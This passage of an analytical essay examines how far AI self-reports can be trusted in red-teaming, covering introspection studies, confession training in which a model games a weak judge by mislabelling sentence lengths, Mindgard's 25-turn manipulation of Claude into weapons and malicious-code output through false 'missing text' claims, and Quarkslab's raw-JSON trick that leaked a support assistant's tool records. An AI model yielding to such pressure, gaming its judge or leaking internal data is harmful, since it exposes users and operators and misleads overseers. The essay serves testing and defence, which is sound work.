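More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2%. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without telling it about the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model briefly simulates its own answer and identifies the property it was asked to predict.

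That would explain where the ability failed. Models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of a reply, both of which depend on more text than a model could simulate in one step. They also showed no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give way to a hint or a challenge 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's behaviour 76.5% of the time.

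Later work disagrees about how general the effect is. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models can differ in training data and built-in tendencies, so one may predict itself better without any introspection. They compared models' answers about the grammar of a sentence with the probabilities those models assign to it. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in certain ways), although the ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed, which seems right.

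The dispute matters less for red-teaming than it might. Even on the most favourable reading, these models can predict some features of their own output, and Binder and colleagues concede that anyone could get the same information by running the model. Predicting the second character of an answer is also very different from knowing how a website handles its links, and no experiment of this kind suggests that a model can detect the software around it.

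### Noticing a change on the inside

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic tested introspection more directly by altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. He recorded the activations while the model read a prompt about a particular word, then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented that concept. He added this pattern to the model's activations during a conversation unrelated to it. In that conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts this way and asked whether it detected one.

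Opus 4.1, which may be the model Andreacchi questioned, did best along with Opus 4. When the injection was at the right depth and strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It did so before writing the word, so it couldn't have taken the hint from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use falsely reported an injected thought. Lindsey also checked that the injections didn't simply make the model say yes, by repeating them with unrelated yes-or-no questions.

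Detection still usually failed, and it failed much more often when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave answers suggesting awareness in 2 of 50 trials. A correct detection also didn't make the rest of the answer reliable. When Lindsey injected patterns with no obvious meaning, the model sometimes detected the injection but named words such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror", with no pattern he could see. He suspects it made them up. An answer can therefore combine a real detection with a made-up description, much as Copilot combined a real parameter with a false account of its status.

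Singh and colleagues question whether a model that passes such a test has detected a change to its activations, since it might only have noticed that something is odd. To test this, they added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, both freely downloadable, passed Lindsey's original test but often classed the obsession prompts as injections too. They still failed to tell the two apart when given a separate option for prompt manipulation.

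The researchers couldn't run this on Lindsey's version of Claude because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access. Claude may be better at it. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could name a concept he had injected while they read a sentence and could also copy out the sentence, so they kept the two at least partly separate. But that doesn't show whether a suitable prompt could pass for an injection, which matters because people question an assistant through prompts.

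The newest result concerns information that a model has but doesn't report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them, and asked the models to identify that sentence. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify it from the activations. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

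| Stage of training | The probe | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion fragments of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a simple classifier could find the information, but the model's answers were no better than chance. Even the finished model's score fell to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers deeper. An assistant's report that it notices nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

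The high score also calls for some caution. The probe beat chance even on an untrained network with random weights, scoring 37.2% against 11.3% in a control with shuffled labels. An alteration of this size evidently leaves an obvious trace, and a model may learn to report that trace without gaining any broader ability to inspect itself. Rubin and colleagues conclude that locating a change doesn't by itself establish introspection, though they don't rule it out.

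### Training a model to confess

If models don't reliably report on themselves, developers can try to train them to. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes an attempt with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After its normal answer, the model writes a confession, which reports how well it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. The confession earns a separate reward based only on its honesty. A model that cheated keeps whatever reward it got for cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

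Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this might work because it is usually easier to admit to cheating, and to prove it, than to construct a convincing lie. In one experiment, they asked a model for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and used a weak model that was bad at counting as the judge. The trained model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of some other length. As training went on, the judge became worse at catching violations, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge graded them.

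This is encouraging evidence about honesty, but less so about self-knowledge, because the model had the letter in its context when it confessed and any reader of the letter could have counted the words. Barak and colleagues raise the possibility that a model confesses more accurately because it has access to its own earlier activations. They hadn't yet tested this by comparing confessions about a model's own work with confessions about another model's, the kind of comparison used in the temperature study.

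They also found that honest confession failed more often when the model had been confused than when it had knowingly misbehaved. A security flaw in the surrounding product is closer to the case of confusion, since the model typically has no information about it. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may confess to what people ask about but not to "questions we did not know to ask", and a red-teamer would most like help with those.

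### What an assertion is worth

The value of a self-report depends on how often the assistant would make the same statement if it were false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester has 1,000 suspected flaws in various products, and 50 of them (5%) are real. When asked whether each flaw exists, the assistant says yes for 60% of the real ones and 30% of the others.

The assistant then asserts 30 of the 50 real flaws and 285 of the 950 imaginary ones. Of its 315 assertions, 30 are true, so the probability that any one of them is real has risen from 5% to about 9.5%:

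P(real | asserted) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.095

The tester then tries each claimed flaw outside the conversation. This test succeeds 90% of the time if the flaw is real and 1% of the time if it isn't, whatever the assistant answered. It therefore succeeds for 27 of the 30 real flaws and about 3 of the 285 imaginary ones, so a flaw that passes has about a 90% chance of being real.

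Nearly all of that confidence comes from the test. A successful test without the conversation would have raised the probability from 5% to about 83%. With a looser test, one that also appeared to succeed in 20% of cases without a real flaw, a flaw that the assistant asserted and that passed the test would be real only 32% of the time. A test that the assistant designs and interprets itself, as Claude 1 did, could easily be this loose.

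Asking again in a new chat adds less than independent evidence would, because an assistant can repeat its mistakes. Five independent assertions in a row would raise the probability from 5% to about 63%, but in the worst case the repeats add nothing to the first.

The assistant's assertions help a tester decide what to test first. In the example, a tester who follows them runs 315 tests and finds 27 real flaws, while one who tests everything runs 1,000 and finds 45. The first tester finds almost twice as many flaws per test but misses 20 that the assistant never asserted, so the assistant's silence or denial is not a good reason to drop a suspected flaw. The assistant sometimes also suggests a possible flaw that wasn't on the list, which may be more useful than its opinion of the ones already there.

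It therefore helps to ask for details that a test could prove wrong, such as the exact name of a function, the value of a setting or the text of an error message. The name `window.claude.complete` was a good lead because one call was enough to show whether the function existed. Claude's description of the second model as a specialised reasoning engine was a poor lead because it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against it.

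## Claude is told that its answers are not arriving

In February 2026 a tester at Mindgard, a security firm that attacks AI products to find their weaknesses, repeatedly and falsely told Claude that parts of its answers hadn't appeared on the screen. Claude wrote that a hidden filter was removing its text. By the end of the conversation, about 25 turns long, it had produced instructions for making an explosive. Mindgard's account, *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, is dated 5 May.

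The prohibited content is behaviour, and a reader can accept that it happened without believing anything Claude wrote about itself. It should be treated separately from Claude's claim about the filter, which is a self-report and is false because the tester had invented the evidence for it.

### From banned words to a menu of prohibited topics

The tester first tried to find out whether different models have different lists of banned words, which might help to identify an unnamed model. Claude (Sonnet 4.5) answered that it had no such list, and the tester disputed this. When Claude wrote an offensive word to show that it could, the tester said the word hadn't appeared.

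For the rest of the conversation, the tester kept falsely reporting missing text, praised Claude's self-awareness, and mentioned the time they were giving up. Claude began to propose tests of its own limits. One of its lists included an item on malicious code and weapons, which the tester chose. Claude's first answers were short and crude, but with encouragement they grew longer and came to include a simple program that destroys a victim's data and, finally, the instructions for the explosive.

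The tester requested this material by choosing an item from a menu and asking for longer answers of the same kind. Mindgard stresses that the tester never asked for any of it, which is true of the wording, since Claude was the first to mention weapons and picked the particular explosive. Mindgard also concedes that this wasn't an innocent chat.

Mindgard's screenshots rightly hide the dangerous parts, but this prevents outsiders from judging whether the instructions would work. The firm calls them precise but mentions no check by a chemist, and a model can confabulate a recipe as easily as a bill number. Claude failed to refuse whether or not the instructions would work.

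The program is the clearer breach of Anthropic's written rules. Anthropic published its last system prompt for Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude app before the test on 18 January 2026. That prompt prohibits malicious code, including ransomware, even when the user has a good reason for wanting it. It also prohibits help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't name ordinary explosives, though Anthropic can hardly have meant to allow them. The prompt for a later model, Opus 4.7, does name them, and instructs the model not to justify an answer by assuming that the user is doing research. In its displayed reasoning, Claude had called the tester's requests "legitimate research". Anthropic dated the Opus 4.7 prompt 16 April, a day before Mindgard first reported the conversation, so the prompt wasn't a response to the report.

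### A filter that wasn't there

Claude's first reaction to the missing word was fairly sensible. In its displayed reasoning, it listed several possible causes, including a filter applied after it wrote its answer and an interface that hid some of the text, and added, "This is a good example of the limits of my self-knowledge." A model's context window contains the text it has written but not the user's screen, so Claude couldn't check the tester's claim. The tester also made the false reports look realistic by saying some milder words had come through, as they would with a real profanity filter.

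Later in the conversation Claude wrote, "We found output filters." The only new evidence since its first guess was more false reports from the tester. Claude's earlier replies may also have contributed, because they stay in the context window, where a guess in one answer can become a premise of the next.

The questioning therefore moved Claude from an answer that was probably right to one that was wrong. Claude had first said it had no list of banned words, which is consistent with the published prompt, since that contains only an instruction to swear rarely. Anthropic may well filter some output, but no filter had removed these words, because the tester could see them.

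Mindgard doesn't claim that the filter was real. Claude might have given the same answers to an honest user who reported missing text because of a faulty browser, and anyone who read only the later answers would have seen what looked like an admission of secret censorship. Readers need the questions as well as the answers, so it also matters that Varonis didn't publish its full conversation with Copilot.

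A few days after the Claude test, Mindgard ran into what was probably a real filter in xAI's Grok 4. According to Mindgard's *Why did Grok generate bomb recipes*, something blocked one of Grok's answers, and the answer came through after the researcher, who suspected a filter, suggested a different format. This is better evidence than a model's opinion about its own filters because it rests on what reached the user. A single success could still be chance, and repeating both formats several times would have helped rule that out.

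Mindgard is not always so careful about self-reports. It cites Claude's displayed reasoning as evidence that the tester's offers of time left Claude "indebted" and more trusting. Yet when Claude produced the explosive instructions, the panel that displays its reasoning gave no summary of what it was planning, so the panel is at best a partial record of how Claude reached an answer. Mindgard is more cautious in a follow-up, *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning*, where it allows that Claude may have been hallucinating when it reported meeting less resistance to one prohibited topic than to another.

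### Why persistence produces admissions

Two tendencies make language models' answers to leading questions hard to trust. One is sycophancy, which training can encourage because developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The other is suggestibility, the tendency to adopt a false premise in a question or remark. A model continues the text it receives, so if that text is written as though a filter exists, a natural continuation will be too.

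The filter episode shows suggestibility more clearly than sycophancy. Claude had no evidence against the tester's claim, and believing the only witness was not unreasonable. To test for sycophancy, a tester would contradict something the model can check, such as a sum or an earlier sentence in the conversation, and see whether the model backs down.

Models don't accept every suggestion. In Lindsey's control trials, the models in public use reported no injected thoughts when he raised the possibility, but the open models that Singh and colleagues tested often did when a prompt asserted an obsession. The experiments used different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the wording, but they suggest that asserting something is riskier than raising it as a possibility. Mindgard's tester repeatedly made assertions.

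Persistence also weakens an admission as evidence, even if the assistant is somewhat more likely to admit to real flaws than to imaginary ones. If the chance of an admission on each turn is p, the chance of at least one admission in n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 10% when the suspected flaw is real and 5% when it isn't, and that 5% of suspected flaws are real:

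| Questions asked | Chance of an admission if the flaw is real | Chance if it isn't | Chance that an admitted flaw is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 8.7% |
| 25 | 93% | 72% | 6.3% |

After 25 questions, an admission barely changes the tester's initial 5% estimate. The calculation treats each turn as independent, but in a real conversation pressure builds and earlier concessions stay in the context window, which probably makes false admissions even more common.

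A tester who reports an admission should therefore say how many questions came before it. It also helps to press the assistant just as hard about a flaw the tester knows doesn't exist. Mindgard in effect did this once, without intending it as a control. The tester knew that no filter had removed the text, but Claude reported one anyway.

### Whether the constitution was to blame

Mindgard blames the attack on Claude's constitution, a long document describing the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training. In Mindgard's view, telling a model that it deserves respect makes it respond to reverence, which attackers can exploit.

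The words Mindgard quotes in support, "Claude is deserving of respectful engagement", appear in the system prompt. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic added them to Sonnet 4.5's prompt on 19 November 2025. Mindgard treats the prompt and the constitution as roughly the same thing, but Anthropic can change the prompt in a day. The constitution influences the model through training, and deleting a sentence afterwards can't remove that influence.

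It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on any version of the constitution. Willison (2025) quotes Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, confirming in December 2025 that the company had trained Claude on an earlier version. But the text under discussion came from Opus 4.5, a later model than the one Mindgard tested.

Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude doesn't need external validation and should feel free to rebuff persistent pressure and psychological tactics, which is roughly the opposite of what Claude did. This doesn't refute Mindgard, because training on a document can have unintended effects. A model that has learned to take an interest in its own nature might be easier to draw into a supposed exploration of its limits.

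But the evidence for that is thin. Claude's displayed reasoning mentioned the tester's respect and deference, so Claude noticed the flattery, but flattery might work just as well on a model never trained on such a document. Mindgard also says it had earlier made Claude spiteful and paranoid by treating it with disrespect. If bad behaviour after either rudeness or praise supports the theory, only a conversation with neither could show whether respect matters.

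Mindgard's test of Grok, a model from a different company, suggests a more general cause. After revealing its system prompt, Grok offered a numbered menu of prohibited topics, and when the researcher let it choose, it wrote instructions for a homemade explosive. Mindgard proposed a "guardrail collapse effect", in which breaking one rule makes a model more likely to break others. This explanation doesn't involve a constitution, and it could account for Claude's behaviour too. However, the two tests weren't equivalent, because the researcher openly urged Grok to cross its boundaries.

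There is also little sign that Claude is unusually easy to manipulate. Mindgard's follow-up describes a March 2026 investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that eight of ten chatbots gave advice on planning a school shooting and that Claude was one of the two that didn't.

### A comparison that could identify the cause

One conversation with one model can't separate the constitution's effect from the effects of everything else that was present. Separating them would require control conditions, which are otherwise identical tests without the suspected cause.

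In September 2025, Sonnet 4.5's prompt stated that everything Claude writes is visible to the person it is talking to. The November version removed that statement and added the sentences about respect. If the attack worked under the November prompt but failed under the September one, either change could be responsible, though the removed statement is more directly relevant to a false claim that text hasn't arrived.

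A tester could vary the two separately. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API, so anyone with API access to the model can supply an edited version.

| Suspected cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| The prompt's sentences about respect | The same model with and without them |
| The missing statement about visibility | The same model with and without it |
| Flattery | The same conversation in neutral wording |
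| False reports of missing text | The same conversation without them |
| Training on the constitution | Two versions of one model, trained with and without it |
| A weakness common to language models | The same conversation with other companies' models |

Outsiders could make all of these comparisons except the one about training, which requires Anthropic's cooperation. Comparing Claude with other companies' models can't replace it, because those models differ from Claude in much more than the constitution.

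A human tester who improvises will also treat each condition a little differently, particularly if they have a theory about which should work. A fixed script avoids this but can't adapt to the answers. Another language model can play the attacker instead, with the same goal and turn limit each time. Every run should start in a fresh conversation, and the people grading the answers shouldn't know which condition each answer came from.

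The number of runs also matters. Suppose the attack succeeds in 60% of runs with the sentences about respect and in 30% without them. With 10 runs of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −12 to +72 percentage points, so the sentences might have no effect. With 50 runs of each, the interval is about 11 to 49 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The report on Claude doesn't compare models, but Mindgard has since done so in another case. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a prompt the firm had used to get graphic images from ChatGPT also worked on Grok, and Mindgard says that it works on a variety of other models. Such a comparison can't identify the cause, but it can show that the attack doesn't require any one company's training document.

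### What one success is enough to show

The model failed even if all of these objections are correct. A safeguard that judges each message separately can easily miss a harmful request that builds up over 25 turns without any single message naming the prohibited content. Mindgard is right that testing with direct questions alone will overlook this weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the company's own earlier tests of the model's safeguards, yet the model still failed in this conversation.

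A single success also matters more when the content is dangerous, because it shows that the model can produce the material, and an attacker can keep trying until it does. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts. Mindgard's follow-up reports that Claude gave detailed advice on a school shooting "after only a few rerolls", meaning that the tester had Claude regenerate its answer, which takes almost no effort.

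The tester carried on from the earlier explosive instructions, so the follow-up isn't an independent repetition. It also doesn't establish that a second model failed, because it describes the original test as a jailbreak of Sonnet 4.5 in one place and attributes the same behaviour to Sonnet 4.6 in another. The first report names only Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.5, and already listed Sonnet 4.6 as the newer model on 16 April, before Mindgard sent its report. Mindgard had received no substantive reply by 6 May. A refusal from a newer model today wouldn't show that the original result was a fluke, because Anthropic has changed the training and the prompt, and the newer model may have been trained on published accounts of the attack. The best way to repeat the test would be to run the old and new models side by side, if Anthropic still offers Sonnet 4.5.

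## A support assistant refuses 130 times, then leaks

The French security firm Quarkslab made more than two hundred attempts to get internal information out of a customer's support assistant. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the first 130 attempts failed and the testers succeeded on attempt 131 by dictating the format of the answer. They eventually obtained the assistant's tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and internal procedures written for support staff, but never its system prompt.

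This case is easier to assess than Copilot's because El Yadini gives the number of failures, while Varonis left out the number of attempts. If the material was genuine, this case also involves a leak rather than a self-report.

### An ordinary question in an unusual format

Quarkslab tested the assistant in the customer's pre-production environment, where a company tries out software before releasing it. The assistant's answers carried a label beginning with "lc_run", which comes from LangChain, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools, document collections and each other. The label gave the testers a rough idea of how the product worked.

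The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself, in a dozen different forms. Some attached such a question to a legitimate one. Others disguised the wording, gave the user or the assistant a role to play, or supplied fake debugging records and tool results. The assistant refused most of the 129 attempts, and none leaked anything. The failed attempts included format tricks aimed at the system prompt, so an unusual format wasn't enough by itself to cause a leak.

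The testers then stopped asking about the assistant and only specified the format of its answers. The first attempt failed, but the next one worked. El Yadini illustrates the method with a question about an insurance claim, requesting the answer first in prose and then as raw JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields. The second answer included the output of the tool that had looked up the claim.

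An invented example shows why the format matters. Suppose the tool returns a record with the claim's status, an internal reference number and a note for staff, and the software puts the whole record into the model's context window. If the customer asks for a normal answer, the model writes that the claim is under review and leaves out the rest, but if the customer asks for raw JSON, the model can reasonably comply by copying the record.

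The same approach exposed the router, which passes each request to one of several specialised agents. It also exposed the configuration of those agents. A small script then collected the contents of the knowledge base, one subject at a time.

### Why a rule about questions misses this

The assistant's guardrail was an instruction in its system prompt. Such an instruction relies on the model to recognise forbidden requests, but a customer's question about their own claim isn't forbidden, and the confidential material appears only in the answer.

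The guardrail may still have done some good, since the system prompt stayed hidden through hundreds of attempts, which is better than usual for such rules. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models a known system prompt and measured how closely the text they extracted matched it in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.719 without a defence and 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. A long description of known attacks reduced it only to 0.587.

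El Yadini recommends filtering the output and calls this "the only fix that holds". A filter is ordinary software between the model and the user, so it can check an answer however innocent the question looked. By this reasoning, LangChain isn't to blame, because the developer decides what to send to the user.

Some experimental evidence supports filtering. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, had a model write its reasoning, its tool calls and its final answer in separate parts, and used a script to return only the final answer. An existing extraction attack then recovered less of the system prompt. But this filter wouldn't reliably stop Quarkslab's method, because the model may put the internal record in the final answer.

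A better filter would pass only what the customer is allowed to see, such as the claim's status and date. Searching answers for forbidden phrases is weaker, partly because an English-only filter is less likely to catch a translation. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) describes asking assistants to translate their hidden instructions into languages such as Finnish or Japanese, then translating the results back. The filter also has to cover every place the model can write. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes extracting a system prompt through form fields when the chat allowed only fixed replies.

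"The only fix" is probably too strong, since developers can also limit what the model receives. If the tool returns only the claim's status, the assistant can't leak the staff note in any format. This doesn't work for internal procedures that the assistant needs to answer questions. Filtering is also harder for these procedures, because a paraphrase can disclose a confidential procedure without repeating any of its wording.

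### How Quarkslab checked that the attack would work again

Since a prompt that works once may fail the next time, Quarkslab combined automated and manual testing. It used PyRIT, an open-source red-teaming tool from Microsoft, to send series of prompts and longer conversations. The testers then re-sent the promising ones by hand in fresh sessions "until they could be reproduced reliably", using Burp Repeater, a standard tool for repeating web requests.

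The fresh sessions matter because one internal record left in the context window may make the model more likely to print another. If the attack works in a new session, it doesn't depend on the earlier conversation. A new session may not remove every influence, though, because some products keep memories for each account. Some also resend stored answers, in which case ten identical replies amount to one observation.

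Testers who pick the best of many prompts can also overestimate how often it works. Suppose they have 20 prompts that each work half the time, and they try each one five times. The chance that at least one prompt works all five times is 1 − (1 − 1/32)²⁰, or about 47%. The testers might then report a perfect record for a prompt that fails half the time. They can avoid this by settling on the wording first and then counting only new tries.

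Screening prompts by repetition is still worthwhile. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared attack prompts accepted after one success with prompts that had to succeed ten times in a row. The second group scored 12 to 30 percentage points higher in a later test that also required ten successes.

Quarkslab couldn't show its customer's system, so it built a mock one to publish. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to help build the support site of a fictional health insurer called MediFail Health. The mock assistant has a router, five agents, four tools, a safety classifier, a guardrail in its system prompt and four invented internal procedures. It runs on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because Quarkslab doesn't know which model the customer used.

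El Yadini rightly says that the mock system, MediFail, shows "the mechanism, not the success rates of the engagement". Its server returns the model's output unchanged, so Quarkslab built in the condition that the attack needs. A successful attack there confirms that a model in this position will copy internal data when someone asks for a suitable format. It can't establish how often the customer's assistant did so, or that the customer's software had exactly the same fault. The original system was more complex and may have used a different model, so its success rate could have been much lower even if the attack worked every time on MediFail.

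### What 129 failures and ten successes can establish

Repeated attacks follow the same formula as repeated questions to Claude. If each of n independent tries has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and 200 tries, this is about 87%, so a campaign as long as Quarkslab's would usually find an attack that works only 1% of the time. The first success identifies an attack to investigate, and the testers need further tries to find out whether it works reliably.

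Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula but warn that it may not fit attackers who adapt or requests that differ in difficulty. For example, suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of success on each try and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 200 times will succeed only about 49% of the time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by letting the chance of success vary from request to request.

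The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on p after 129 failures and no successes. Setting (1 − p)¹²⁹ equal to 0.05 gives p = 2.3%. With any higher chance of success, 129 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

That bound assumes 129 tries of the same thing, and Quarkslab's attempts differed. It still holds for their average chance of success if the attempts were independent, but we can learn little from it about any one technique. A technique that worked 60% of the time but that the testers tried only three times would fail all three times in 6.4% of cases. The bound also doesn't cover techniques that nobody had tried yet. If the testers had stopped at attempt 129 and reported that attacks succeed less than 2.3% of the time, readers would have applied that figure to the assistant in general, though it covered only the questions the testers had asked.

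Even if every try is identical, a run of failures doesn't rule out a later success. If the true chance were 2.3% per try, another 200 tries would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about test problems that a model has never solved. The model may still have a small chance of solving such a problem on each try, so its chance of solving it at least once over many more tries could be close to 100%.

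Nguyen and colleagues observed something similar in a real model, the small, open Llama 2-7B. They gave it 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, none of their three scoring methods counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the method that used another language model as the judge counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, but a tester who asked each question once would have found only refusals.

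Once the testers have a promising prompt, they need to know how often it works. Quarkslab's new approach failed once and then succeeded, and one success in two tries is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Ten successes in ten tries would narrow that range to about 69% to 100%. The lower bound comes from the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, which finds the rate p at which ten successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time, by solving p¹⁰ = 0.025. The method uses 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% risk of error equally between the two ends. The 2.3% bound above is one-sided and puts the whole risk at one end. Calculated that way, ten out of ten would give a lower bound of 74%.

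The usual textbook interval, which relies on the normal curve, works poorly for samples this small. After ten successes in ten tries, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals did best on simulated yes-or-no data. Wilson's method gives a lower bound of 72% here, so the choice between it and the exact method makes little practical difference. For very rare events, more data helps more than a better formula. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper-Pearson lower bound stays at zero until a tester sees at least one harmful output.

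### What counts as a success

Every rate depends on a rule for deciding which answers count. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack worked in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a familiar refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers the researchers examined from one of the models, 31 just translated the request back into English.

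A test for leaks can go wrong in the same way. If any reply in JSON counts as a success, an assistant that invents plausible records will have a high leak rate without disclosing anything. A stricter rule would count only replies that contain a particular piece of internal data that the tester can check.

The judge can also be inconsistent. Monteuuis and colleagues had a language model judge each attack ten times and counted it as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". One attack succeeded 86% of the time when the judge ran at a temperature of 0, which removes nearly all randomness from its choices, but only 32% of the time when the judge ran at a temperature of 1. The temperature of the model under attack mattered less, changing rates by at most 18 percentage points and in no consistent direction. The drop from 86% to 32% in this experiment came entirely from the judge, although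 their abstract suggests that jailbreak prompts are themselves unreliable.

Anyone who wants to repeat a finding therefore needs more than the prompt that worked:

| What to report | Why another tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A product can keep its name when the model behind it changes |
| Date and time | The developer can match the test to a release and to its own logs |
| Settings | Temperature, tools, memory and the type of account can change the answer |
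| Full conversation | An earlier message may have supplied the answer or weakened a refusal |
| Number of attempts | One success in one try means something different from one in 200 |
| Failures | They show how often the successful prompt fails and which approaches didn't work |
| Scoring rule | "Success" could mean any non-refusal or a checked copy of a real document |

The number of tries allowed per request belongs with the scoring rule because allowing more tries changes what a success rate measures, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a complete procedure for similar reasons, noting that choices unrelated to the attack could affect the results of earlier tests.

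Testers may be unable to get some of these details. Quarkslab couldn't name the customer's model, which is common when testing someone else's product. Testers can still report the product, its address, the date and any identifiers that came with the answers. Run labels like the ones on this assistant's replies could help the owner find the same conversations in its records.

### When the system changes after the test

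Even with a full report, others may not be able to repeat the result, because the company that runs the assistant can change the model, the system prompt or a filter on its own servers without visibly changing the product. TechRadar reported that Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw this way. A prompt that worked every time can fail every time a day later, and that doesn't make the original result false.

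*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after researchers released an early set of jailbreak prompts, one method's success rate against OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, as measured in June 2024. Safety patches probably caused the drop. Anyone who first tried the prompts that month might have concluded that the original researchers had exaggerated.

Counting how often a prompt works before the change helps to distinguish a patch from bad luck. If the prompt worked once and then failed once, chance could explain it. If it worked in ten tries out of ten and later failed in ten out of ten, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If ten successes were spread at random over twenty tries, the probability that they would all fall in the first ten is 1 in 184,756. Something must have changed between the two sets, but an expired login or a lost connection to the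 knowledge base could have the same effect as a patch, so the tester should also check that the assistant still answers ordinary questions from the same documents.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) addresses the problem by giving the exact dates of its tests, 20 August to 10 September 2025, and describing its results as snapshots of the systems at that time. Testers can do more if they act before they report the flaw, because nobody can supply a missing count after it is fixed. They can record the successful tries, repeat them on a second account and ask a colleague to run them independently.

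Mock systems also make results easier to reproduce, because a developer can keep the software, documents and settings fixed, along with the model if it is downloadable. Quarkslab's mock assistant depends on a model that OpenAI hosts, so it may not always behave as it did in November 2026. Readers never had access to the customer's pre-production system, so the mock version is the only one they could hope to reproduce.

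Updates can also reopen old flaws. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security-relevant event, particularly when the assistant has tools or private data. For a flaw like Quarkslab's, the owner could save the successful prompts and run them again after each update, just as software companies rerun tests for ordinary bugs.

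### Telling a real leak from an invented one

A repeatable answer may still be invented. A language model is trained on a great deal of JSON, so it can produce a convincing record of a claim that doesn't exist. Even when the record is real, the model writes out a copy of it and may drop a field or change a number, although the testers asked for "raw" output.

The best check is to compare the leaked text with the original. Quarkslab was working for the system's owner, who could in principle compare every record and procedure with its own files. MediFail makes this easier because its four procedures are fictional. The model can't have learned them in training, so if it reproduces one closely, the text must have come from its context window. With the owner's agreement, testers can do the same with a real system by adding a random ten-digit number to an internal document. If the number turns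 up in an answer, it almost certainly came from the document, because a guess has a one in ten billion chance of matching it.

People testing someone else's product usually can't check an extracted prompt against the original. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues instead compared independent extractions with one another. They sent up to 105 differently worded requests for the same hidden prompt, each in a fresh conversation, assuming that genuine copies would resemble one another more than invented ones. They then trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions of known prompts to estimate how much of the true text an extraction contained, based on how it compared with the others.

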